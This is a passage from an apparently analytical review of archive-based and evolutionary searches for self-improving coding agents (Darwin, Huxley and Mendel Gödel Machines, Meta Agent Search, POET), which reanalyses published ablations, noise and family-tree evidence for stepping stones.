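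One axis of the grid is the number of values the learner observes, up to 512, divided into ranges of about 50. The other is the number of nodes in the reward program's syntax tree. Both measure the code or its output format, but the first clearly affects learning, because a learner that observes 10 values faces a different problem from one that observes 200. However, two sets of 10 values could contain entirely different information and still share a cell.

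Each search tried 30 candidates, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at least half of the candidates opened a new cell instead of competing with an earlier design. With so few candidates, the grid worked more as a record of variety than as a way to pick the best design of each kind. Jaswal and colleagues say it still kept the search from refining a single design over and over.

Each candidate's score came from training three learners with different random starts. Because the best of 30 noisy scores is probably too high, ten new learners were then trained with each winning design. These succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on three grid-world tasks, and 45% and 48% of the time on two robot tasks. Searches that changed only the rewards fell to 1% on the hardest grid-world task, and searches that changed only the observations scored 0% on one of the robot tasks. This is good evidence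 for designing rewards and observations together. The comparison did not include a search without the cells, so it does not show whether they helped.

### What a good descriptor must do

A descriptor must give an agent nearly the same value each time the agent runs. Researchers can check this by running a few agents several times and comparing the spread within each agent with the spread between agents. Measurements of code pass this check easily. Descriptors based on behaviour need enough tasks or runs to average out the noise, or an agent near the edge of a cell may land in a different cell each time. Guo and colleagues address this by periodically retesting the programs in their archive.

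A measure of behavior must also vary among competent agents. Whether an agent can edit a file separates working agents from broken ones but does not distinguish the working ones from each other. Pass/fail lists have the same problem as scores rise. In the Polyglot searches that used Yan and colleagues' own method, even the fifth-best agent failed at most two of the 60 tasks, so no two of the top five could differ on more than four tasks, and two runs of a single agent might differ on that many.

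The hardest requirement is that the descriptor should predict which designs can be developed into better ones. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, distinguish descriptors that describe real differences from those that help a search succeed. They had a language model propose several descriptors for each of four robot tasks, and kept a separate grid for each descriptor. This method found more successful movements than a search with a single descriptor written by experts, even though the experts' descriptor captured the important differences. The expert descriptor left the search with too few designs to build on, although the researchers expect it to cover more kinds of movement in longer runs. The two searches also used different numbers of descriptors, so the comparison doesn't show how much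 the type of descriptor mattered.

Researchers could test descriptors directly by pairing archived agents that have equal scores but different descriptor values. They would run several searches of the same length from each agent and compare the best descendants. If the descriptor values did not predict which agents had better descendants, using them to choose parents would add variety without helping the search.

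## Do archives beat simpler searches in controlled comparisons?

Measuring how agents differ is worthwhile only if a varied archive helps the search. The most direct test is to run the same search with and without one. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, changing one part of the system at a time.

### Removing parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot | What the gap from the full system measures |
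|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | |
| Always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | The ability to go back after a bad change, plus breadth |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Breadth, meaning the use of parents other than the top scorer |
| Keep the archive, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | Whether improved agents write better changes |

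The search that always modifies the latest agent is a weak baseline because it cannot undo a harmful change. A search can do that without an archive by saving a copy of the best agent so far. Based on the scores in the table, modifying the best agent instead of the latest one closes roughly two-thirds of the gap with the archive search, or 16.7 of 27 points on SWE-bench and 16 of 24 on Polyglot. Only the remaining 10.3 and 8 points can be due to the archive's breadth.

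The search with a fixed modifier scored about the same as the search that modified only the best agent, so removing self-improvement lowered the score about as much as removing breadth. The comparison doesn't include the fourth combination, in which the original agent writes every change and always modifies the best agent. If that search scored about 29% on SWE-bench, breadth and self-improvement would each add about ten points alone. If it scored about 39%, breadth would add nothing unless the agents were also getting better at modifying code.

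The full system's 80 attempts on SWE-bench also produced more agents that could still edit code, about 41 compared with 26 each for the latest-agent and fixed-modifier searches.

### How reliable are the gaps?

On Polyglot, the eight-point advantage of breadth could easily be luck. On SWE-bench, the reliability of the 10.3-point gap depends on whether the final agents attempted 60 tasks or 200. If both attempted 200, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the gap is about two standard errors. If the agent from the best-only search attempted just 60, the standard error is about 7 points and the gap is 1.4 standard errors. These are rough calculations from the published figures, not Zhang and colleagues' own, and they treat the two samples as independent. Both agents faced some of the same tasks, and allowing for this would make the gap somewhat more convincing.

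Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates every search's result by a similar amount. If every agent had a true success rate of 30%, the luckiest of 41 would score about 43% on 60 tasks, and the luckiest of 26 would score about 42%. The full system's larger number of working agents therefore inflates its top score by only about one percentage point more.

Noise does more damage to a search that always modifies the top-scoring agent than to one that can modify any agent in its archive. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 35% scores 45% by luck, and one of its children has a true rate of 40%. The child replaces its parent only if it scores above 45%, and the chance of that on 60 tasks is about one in five. Otherwise the search keeps modifying the weaker agent. An archive search would probably try both. Part of the ten-point gap may therefore come from the archive's tolerance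 of noise rather than from stepping stones, and a simpler search might get the same protection by retesting its top agent.

Chance also affects the course of a whole search, but Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The scores from its three runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points, assuming scores follow a normal distribution. The simpler searches may vary more, because a search that follows a single agent depends heavily on a few early changes.

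Comparing strategies on a single run each can easily lead to the wrong winner. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three program-evolution strategies 40 times on each of five tasks. On Cloudcast, a data-transfer planning task, the EvoX strategy had the worst average result, but its best run beat the best run of either other strategy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, also found large differences between runs when coding agents had 12 to 24 hours to design another agent.

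A proper comparison would be expensive. If each search's results had a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need about five runs of each to detect a ten-point difference reliably. At $22,000 a run, the ten runs would cost about $220,000.

### Repeated runs in *Hyperagents*

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did repeat their searches, running each version of their system five times, for 100 rounds each time. The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the procedure for modifying agents. Each run covered two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out test tasks, with 95% intervals.

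| Search | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, with archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive, but the original meta agent writes every change | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The full system did significantly better than the search with no archive on both kinds of task. If the test compared the runs in five pairs, the full system must have scored higher in every pair, because an exact signed-rank test on five pairs cannot otherwise reach p < 0.05. This is better evidence than a single run. But the baseline is again a search that always modifies the latest agent, and here each new agent replaced its predecessor automatically. *Hyperagents* does not include a search that builds only on the best agent, so the result shows the value of being able to return to earlier agents but provides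 little evidence about the value of breadth.

The zeros on paper review also make the archive look more decisive than it was. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so a search that never fixed the format also ended at zero. The median without an archive was 0.0, which means at least three of the five runs scored zero, but the interval suggests that another run reached 0.560. Having an archive was not enough either, since the median stayed at 0.0 when the search kept an archive but the original meta agent wrote every change.

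### Putting past designs in the prompt

Meta Agent Search, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, shows its whole archive to the model that writes the next agent. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether this helps. In their experiments GPT-4o wrote 30 new agents per search, and the agents themselves ran on GPT-3.5. The searches differed only in which designs and scores GPT-4o could see:

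- **All past designs:** the seven human designs that started the search and every agent written since.
- **No past designs:** only the seven starting designs.
- **Best seven:** the seven highest scorers so far, whether human designs or new ones.

El and colleagues ran each search three times and took the agent with the highest training score from each run. The table compares these agents with the best starting design on new questions.

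| Questions | Best starting design | All past designs | No past designs | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Agents scored lower on average when GPT-4o saw the full archive than when it saw none of the agents the search had written. Maths accounts for about three-quarters of the difference. Across the other three sets of questions, the difference averages 1.3 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Showing the full archive also made each new design more expensive as the prompt grew, and the resulting agents cost the most to run.

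El and colleagues conclude that showing the best seven designs improves performance. This clearly did better than showing all of them, but it beat showing no past designs only on training scores, where the best 15 agents averaged 53.1 with the best seven and 51.2 with none. On the test questions, the search that ignored its past designs scored 0.7 points higher. That search still saw seven human designs, so the experiment tests whether adding the search's own discoveries to some good examples helps, and the results show little or no benefit.

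El and colleagues also compared which questions the agents solved. Agents from the best-seven search were the most alike, and those from the search with all past designs were the least alike. This comparison used cosine similarity, which exaggerates the variety of weak agents, and the best 15 agents from the all-designs search averaged only 44.0 in training. However, Hamming distance showed a similar trend.

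Counting a question as solved if at least one of the 90 agents from three runs got it right, the agents solved 94.2% of the questions when the search was shown all its past designs, 95.9% when it was shown none and 94.4% when it was shown the best seven. Two of the four question sets are multiple choice, and 90 agents guessing independently would get almost every question in those sets right at least once, so high coverage on them means little. Still, the search that was shown none of its own designs covered no fewer questions than the others.

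### Independent sampling at equal budget

A search that ignores its past designs is close to independent sampling, which gives a model the same prompt many times and keeps the best result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and Meta Agent Search at designing agent scaffolds for competition maths. Independent sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and Meta Agent Search up to 90.

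When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winning scaffolds ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a given run. On new questions, all three searches did worse than majority voting, a simple scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Noise seems to be the main reason, since searches of this kind typically score each scaffold on about 100 answers. The winners lost more than ten points on the next year's questions, while majority voting lost about five. When the researchers retested the most promising scaffolds before choosing one, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers. One of the researchers, Sebastian Risi, works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, so the criticism comes partly from inside that company.

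Gideoni and colleagues also gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A variant that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these results could change.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analyses 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks. Each evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included earlier programs, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as much computing.

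With equal tokens, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 comparisons and trailed it by 1% in another. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem. This problem asks for points to be placed inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good solution to this problem keeps improving it, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, while independent sampling had nearly stopped, so evolution's lead would probably grow with more tokens.

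Evolution's largest apparent lead over independent sampling came from a scoring error. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and evolution's best program scored five times as high as the best independent sample by scheduling only 3 of them. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the lead shrank to 2%.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) offers more support for evolution. It searches for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. Each method had ten runs of 64 programs each. The evolutionary searches kept improving as they wrote more programs, but prompting alone gained little after its first attempts. The comparison matched the number of programs but not the number of tokens, which probably favoured evolution.

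Repeatedly improving one good program might have worked as well as evolution on such tasks, so evolution's success does not show that it needed an archive. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested this simpler method. Hill Sampling asks a model for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well, and stores nothing else. It did better than repeatedly editing the original program on two mathematical problems, packing circles into a square and Erdős's minimum-overlap problem. On a third, about sets of whole numbers, the methods did about equally well.

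Beck and colleagues then tried to improve Hill Sampling on the Erdős problem by adding features typical of archive searches. They kept several top programs, added programs unlike the top ones, evolved separate subpopulations, and showed the model several good programs at once. All of these changes lowered the score. This is the most direct test of breadth in program search, and it counts against archives. However, each method had only a few runs, and they chose the Erdős problem because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement, which makes it a poor test of whether keeping intermediate programs leads to better ones later.

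### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because archives are used in two ways. An archive can supply a parent, which is a complete working program that the model can leave mostly unchanged, or it can supply examples to show in the prompt. El and colleagues' results are evidence against filling the prompt with every past design, but not against the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents never see the rest of the archive.

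Examples can also anchor a model, so it considers fewer alternatives. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents work on ten software design problems, with 20 trials per condition. Some teams received an earlier team's work on the same problem. The same model then judged how many of the known design choices each team had discussed.

One problem was to design a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other software on a group of computers. Teams without examples discussed 48% of the choices, compared with 33% for teams that saw an earlier team's code and 26% for teams that saw a transcript of its discussion. Earlier code had the opposite effect with a rate limiter, which restricts how often users can call a service. Teams without examples went straight to a standard solution and discussed only 3% of the choices, while teams that saw earlier code discussed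 37%.

Vigraham reports a correlation of −0.82 between how widely teams explored on their own and how much they benefited from earlier work. The correlation depends heavily on one problem, the rate limiter. Without it, the correlation for transcripts, recalculated from the published figures, falls to about −0.3. A more robust result is that both code and transcripts reduced exploration on all nine other problems, though often not significantly.

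Anchoring would explain why Meta Agent Search found better maths agents when it started from an empty archive. It fits El and colleagues' results less well, because an anchored model should write similar agents, and their agents differed most when GPT-4o saw every past design. A long prompt full of failed designs may instead have led to more failures. Examples can also help, as showing earlier programs did on several of Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical problems.

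The number of attempts may explain why building on the best program worked so well for Hill Sampling but less well in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hill Sampling can try 512 edits of one program in a single round, while the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote 80 agents in its entire run. A search with hundreds of attempts has a good chance of improving its best program directly, even when this requires several changes at once, but it makes more sense to spread only a few attempts over several parents.

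Some scores are also more reliable than others. A computer can check a circle packing almost exactly, so the program with the top score is the best one found. Agents' scores are much noisier, so keeping several parents is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. In Gideoni and colleagues' maths experiment, retesting the leading scaffolds improved the final choice, but replacing independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve did not.

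## What do the family trees of self-improving coding agents show?

Final scores show which search did better, but not how it found its best agents. For that, we can look at the search's family tree, which records each agent's parent. Zhang and colleagues present the tree from their SWE-bench run as evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive supplied stepping stones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tree

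The tree begins with agent 0, the simple two-tool agent, and grows over 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues traced the best agent's lineage back to the start and found that two agents in it, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The search kept building on that path and eventually produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues also point to agent 24, from which many later agents descend.

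Agents in this run gained a tool for viewing selected lines of a file, as well as the one for replacing an exact passage. They also gained workflows that try a task several times, use earlier attempts to inform later ones, and have a model choose the best attempt.

Scores on 60 tasks are too noisy to establish that the agents at the two dips were weaker than their parents. At a success rate of 30%, the difference between a parent's score and its child's has a standard error of about 6 points. The dips are therefore not good evidence for keeping weak agents, even though a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. Suppose a lineage rises from 20% to 50% in eight equal steps, so each child is truly 3.75 points better than its parent. Each child would still have about a 27% chance of scoring below its parent, so the lineage would show about two dips on average.

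Parent selection makes false dips more common because it favours high scorers, some of which were lucky. A child that is exactly as good as a lucky parent will usually score lower. Real falls are common too. In *AgentGA* (2026), a search for code solutions in which new agents inherit a parent's files, 44.2% of 2,156 scored experiments did worse than the parent.

Even a real dip would show only that one of the best agent's ancestors was weaker than its own parent. Zhang and colleagues chose this lineage because it ended in the best agent, and a fair test would also include weak agents that had no strong descendants. The later improvements might have worked just as well if applied to the weak agent's parent. The published tree does not show that any later change depended on what the agents at iterations 4 and 56 had added.

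Prolific ancestors, like dips, can arise by chance. Suppose 41 working agents join the starting agent one at a time, and each descends from a randomly chosen agent already in the tree. In about half of such trees, the first child is an ancestor of at least 20 of the 40 later agents. Agent 24 is harder to explain this way. Roughly half of the children worked, so it was probably about the twelfth working child. An agent in that position would have two descendants on average and a 2% chance of ten or more.

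However, the Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents when it chooses parents. These agents get more children whether or not the children improve on them, so a large clade (an agent and all its descendants) partly reflects the selection rule. It would be better evidence if agent 24's children improved more than the children of other agents with similar scores.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

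Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, used the family tree to guide the search itself. They argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become, and call this the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch". Their search instead judges a potential parent by the results of its whole clade:

clade estimate = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

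The search, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, works as follows:

1. Decide whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. If N is the number of tests so far, the search creates an agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree. A budget of 800 tests therefore produces about 55 agents.
2. To create an agent, draw a random number for each existing agent from a distribution based on its clade's passes and failures. The agent with the highest number becomes the parent.
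3. To test an agent, make similar draws using each agent's own passes and failures, and give the winner one more task.
4. When the budget runs out, return the agent whose success rate looks best on a cautious reading of its results. This avoids choosing an agent that passed two tests out of two.

Steps 2 and 3 use Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing effort between options that look good and options that have had few trials. The number drawn for a clade with one pass in two tests could be almost anything, because its distribution is wide, while the number for a clade with 50 passes in 100 tests will usually fall between 40% and 60%. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the search concentrates on the clades with the best records.

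Testing one task at a time also saves effort, because this search can abandon an agent after a few failures and return to an older one. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead gives each new agent a batch of tests immediately.

An invented example shows how an agent can score lower than another and still have the better clade. Agents P and Q each have two children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

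| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade total | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 (40%) | 18 and 15 | 57 of 180 | 31.7% |
| Q | 18 (30%) | 27 and 30 | 75 of 180 | 41.7% |

Given a choice between P and Q, the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick P more than twice as often as Q, because P scored higher and both have the same number of children. Thompson sampling on the clade totals would pick Q about 98% of the time.

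The difference is smaller in practice than this suggests, because Q's two children are also candidates and both score well. When choosing among all six agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick Q or one of its children about 76% of the time. The clade estimate mainly affects whether the search returns to Q to start another branch. For an agent with no children, the clade estimate is just its own score, so it adds no information about a new agent's potential.

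### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a search could behave exactly like the proof-based Gödel machine if it knew the true value of each clade, meaning the expected performance of the agent that the search would finally select from it. The theorem has these conditions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so earlier events do not affect an agent's expected result on a task.
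- Finding proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, limited budget.

The proof relies on the fact that, in this setting, the machine holds one parent and one child and chooses which to modify next. It can never return to an agent outside the chosen agent's clade, so the clade's value is the expected result of that choice. Choosing the agent whose clade has the higher value is therefore optimal.

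The theorem does not support keeping an archive, because its machine permanently discards whichever agent it rejects. It also assumes the true values are known, while the actual search only estimates them from past tests. The estimate is an average, so it could undervalue a clade that contains one excellent agent and many poor ones. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing promising agents more often, which gives those agents more weight in the average.

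### Does the clade estimate predict better descendants?

Wang and colleagues checked their claim about the mismatch using completed search trees. For each agent, they compared the measure a search uses to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. They calculated the clade estimate without the agent's own tests or the whole branch containing its best descendant, so the estimate did not include the result it was meant to predict.

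The table shows the correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. SICA is an earlier self-improving coding agent that always modifies the best version so far. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose predictions are based on more tests.

| Measure | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
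|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade estimate has the highest correlation in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench is small without weighting. Measurement error weakens the correlation for individual scores, so the clade estimate could lead even if agents had no hidden potential that their scores miss. If agents' true success rates and the errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 6 points, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.71. A clade estimate has less error because it pools the tests of several closely related agents. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test each parent on as many tasks as its clade had attempted and see whether the clade estimate still predicted better.

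The agents in these trees are also not all independent cases. A parent, its child and its grandchild may all have the same best descendant, so one successful branch can supply several points in the correlation.

Wang and colleagues then ran all three systems from the same starting agent with a budget of 800 tests. They reported computing time as allocated processor-hours.

| System | SWE-bench subset | Hours | Polyglot | Hours |
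|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which is well within sampling error. Its advantage in time is much larger, but the clade estimate may not be the reason, because it also tests one task at a time and starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free. Testing a version that keeps both features but chooses parents by their own scores would show how much the clade estimate contributes.

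A longer run with 8,000 tests raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The improved agent also scored 40.1% on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used. On those tasks, its starting version scored 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same model. The search can therefore produce a competitive agent, but this run did not include a rival search for comparison.

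### Sharing discoveries between branches

Weng and colleagues measured how much the Darwin Gödel Machine loses because its branches cannot share improvements. They identified nine important tool improvements in their searches. The best agent from a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine had five of them, while the other four were on separate branches.

In their own search, Group-Evolving Agents, each of the two parents reads a shared collection of both agents' past code changes, failed attempts and test results before modifying its own code. The best agent from this search had eight of the nine improvements. Weng and colleagues gave both searches the same number of agents and similar budgets:

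| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | 71.0% | 88.3% |

Sharing may not explain all of these large gaps. Group-Evolving Agents also chooses parents partly for the novelty of the tasks they solve, which the other search does not. The two SWE-bench scores seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% matches 34 of 60 tasks and 71.0% matches 355 of 500, and neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks in the other set. Both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so some of the improvement in each run came from the stronger model.

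Weng and colleagues also report that their best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the best agent from the other search. The higher count is only weak evidence of success, because an agent that learns from two parents naturally has more ancestors than an agent that learns from one.

In a separate experiment, Weng and colleagues tested sharing more directly by inserting bugs into agents and counting the rounds needed to repair them. Repairs took 1.4 rounds on average over five trials when the agents had access to a bug-free agent's experience, compared with 5 rounds without it. This shows that an agent can learn from a relative that already has the answer, which is easier than combining two incomplete ideas.

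### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added a more focused kind of sharing to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their search keeps its way of choosing what to test and modify, but gives the agent one of three kinds of evidence when it edits its code:

- its attempt at one task that it failed;
- its attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness;
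- its failed attempt at a task, together with another lineage's attempt at the same task.

In the last case, if the other agent succeeded, the failing agent looks for what the successful one did differently and adapts the idea to its own code instead of copying files. If both failed, the search edits the agent with the better record.

Liu and colleagues describe one such transfer on a JavaScript exercise about chess queens. Agent 6 was the first on its branch to solve the exercise, after the branch had learned to treat tests as strict specifications of names, values and error messages. Its relative, agent 8, kept this habit. The search then modified an agent on a separate branch using agent 8's successful attempt, and the resulting child, agent 15, also solved the exercise.

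They also explain mathematically why comparisons should help. Suppose an agent has 100 features, each task needs five of them, and one of those five is faulty. After one failure, an editor that picks one of the five at random has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault. If two failures have the same cause, the editor can consider only the features that both tasks need. There are on average 1 + 4²/99, or about 1.16, of these, so the chance of picking the fault rises to at least 86%. Another agent's success on the same task can also narrow the search, because the fault can't be in a feature that works in the successful agent and is identical in the failing one. These results depend on the failures being related and on the model identifying what they have in common. In simulations where comparisons did not improve diagnosis, the advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine disappeared.

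The main Polyglot experiment used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 tests and 24 modifications per search. The table also shows each final agent's results on the tests available when the search selected it.

| Search | Tests before selection | Score in those tests | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 14 | 71% | 77.9% |
| Mendel, without another lineage's attempts | 16 | 88% | 74.6% |
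| Mendel, without comparisons between tasks | 50 | 84% | 79.7% |
| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 35 | 91% | 93.2% |

The full system produced a good agent, which later solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the whole benchmark (93.3%), but it is less clear that cross-lineage evidence made the difference. The version without it scored slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it could still compare tasks. Each search also picked its final agent after very few tests, so some of the differences may come from which agent it happened to pick. For example, one agent seemed to solve 88% of tasks but scored 74.6% in the final test.

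The advantage was smaller in other experiments. On a 60-task SWE-bench subset, both searches started from 68.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3%. With another model, the scores were 41.7% and 40.0%, a difference of one task. But the Polyglot agents differed more on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder repair benchmark, where the Mendel agent scored 26.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the starting agent 16.7%.

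If sharing does help, it gives researchers a different reason to keep an archive. An old agent can be useful because it solved a task that a better agent failed, even if nobody modifies it again. The family tree would not show this influence, since agent 8 is not among agent 15's ancestors. This use of the archive is also more selective than putting every past design in the prompt, which did not help Meta Agent Search.

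### Would the same improvements have appeared anyway?

A branch matters less if other branches can easily discover the same thing. *SelfSearch* (2026) lists the changes made in two lineages that can learn from each other. The first gained exact-text replacement in its first generation and the ability to view selected lines in its second. The other gained the same two tools one generation later, perhaps by copying them from the first.

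The Darwin Gödel Machine had already produced both of these tools, starting from a different agent and using a different model. Such editing tools are common in human-made coding agents, so language models probably learned about them in training. If a search had lost the branch where one of these tools first appeared, another branch would probably have produced it soon after. Neither tool therefore seems to be a true stepping stone, which should be harder to replace.

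Merging improvements can also reduce the need for long-lived branches. The system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) creates seven children from one parent and combines their changes into a single new agent. After six accepted updates, its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. Each round explores several directions without returning to an old, weak agent. But most of the alternative versions in the comparison ran only once, so it is unclear whether merging beats choosing the best child.

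### How to test for a stepping-stone effect

Researchers could check whether an ancestor really was weak by testing it and its parent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which would reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores to about 2 points. This would cost about $2,900 per agent at the prices Zhang and colleagues paid. They ran follow-up tests only on top scorers, so they did not recheck the weaker ancestors.

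A second test is to remove the weak ancestor's change from the final agent. If the agent at iteration 56 introduced something that later improvements needed, removing it should make the final agent much worse. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this, but it is possible because they publish the changes that led to their best agents. Later code may need repairs before it runs without the missing part.

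Removing the change shows whether the final agent needs it, but not whether the search could have found another route. To find out, researchers would have to make copies of the archive as it was just after the weak agent appeared, delete that agent from half of them, and run the search again from each copy. If the copies with the weak agent usually produced better final agents, the weak agent would be a stepping stone. Rerunning the last 24 rounds of the SWE-bench search would cost about $6,600 each time, so five runs with the agent and five without would cost about $66,000. Polyglot would be much cheaper, since Zhang and colleagues spent about $5 to test an agent on 60 tasks there.

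No one has reported this experiment for any of the four family trees. The closest work is *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which tests whether selection rules choose parents that go on to improve. The researchers assembled pools of four parents, grew three branches from each parent and recorded which parent led to the most improvement. They checked whether the rules from three systems, including HyperAgents, would have picked that parent. The rules did better than the 25% expected from random choice on coding tasks, but worse on general tasks. The experiment covers only the next modification, so it could miss an agent whose value appears several generations later.

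Researchers should also grow a tree by choosing parents at random, with the same budget and tests. If the best agents in random trees have just as many dips and ancestors with many descendants, those features are not evidence for a particular way of choosing parents. If a random tree also reaches the same final score, the selection rule adds little. Lehman and Stanley included a random control in their maze experiments, but the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines and Group-Evolving Agents were compared only with other guided searches.

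All of these tests need repeated runs, which are rare in this research. Liu and colleagues say cost limited how many independent runs they could report. Cheaper models make repetition more realistic. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on experiments covering three systems, less than a quarter of the cost of the original Darwin Gödel Machine run.

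## Can tasks and agents be generated together?

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines all searched on fixed sets of tasks. A fixed set becomes less useful for guiding a search once agents solve nearly all of it, because the scores then barely separate a better agent from a slightly worse one. Two agents that each have a 99% chance of solving a task get different results on it about 2% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if each has an even chance. Tasks that almost no agent can solve are just as uninformative. *DarwinX* (2026) searched over an archive of scaffolds and raised success on one set of web tasks from 43.5% to 93.0%, so even a perfect agent would score only seven points higher. Memorisation can also hide differences between agents, because a model that remembers the published repair to a bug may pass the test whatever its scaffold does.

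A search that generated tasks as well as agents could keep the tasks at a useful level of difficulty. Clune had helped build such a system by 2019, and he counts learning environments as the third pillar of his programme.

### POET

Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley developed POET at Uber AI Labs and described it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, and each environment is an obstacle course. A short list of numbers specifies the height of a course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the roughness of its ground, and the height and number of its steps. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

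POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It trains every walker on its own course, and at intervals it also does the following:

1. Pick courses whose walkers score at least 200, and randomly change some of their numbers, for example by widening the gaps.
2. Try the parent course's walker on each new course. Keep the course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300, so that it is neither too hard nor too easy, and give priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
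3. Try every walker on every other course. If a visiting walker beats the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.
4. If there are more than 20 courses, retire the oldest.

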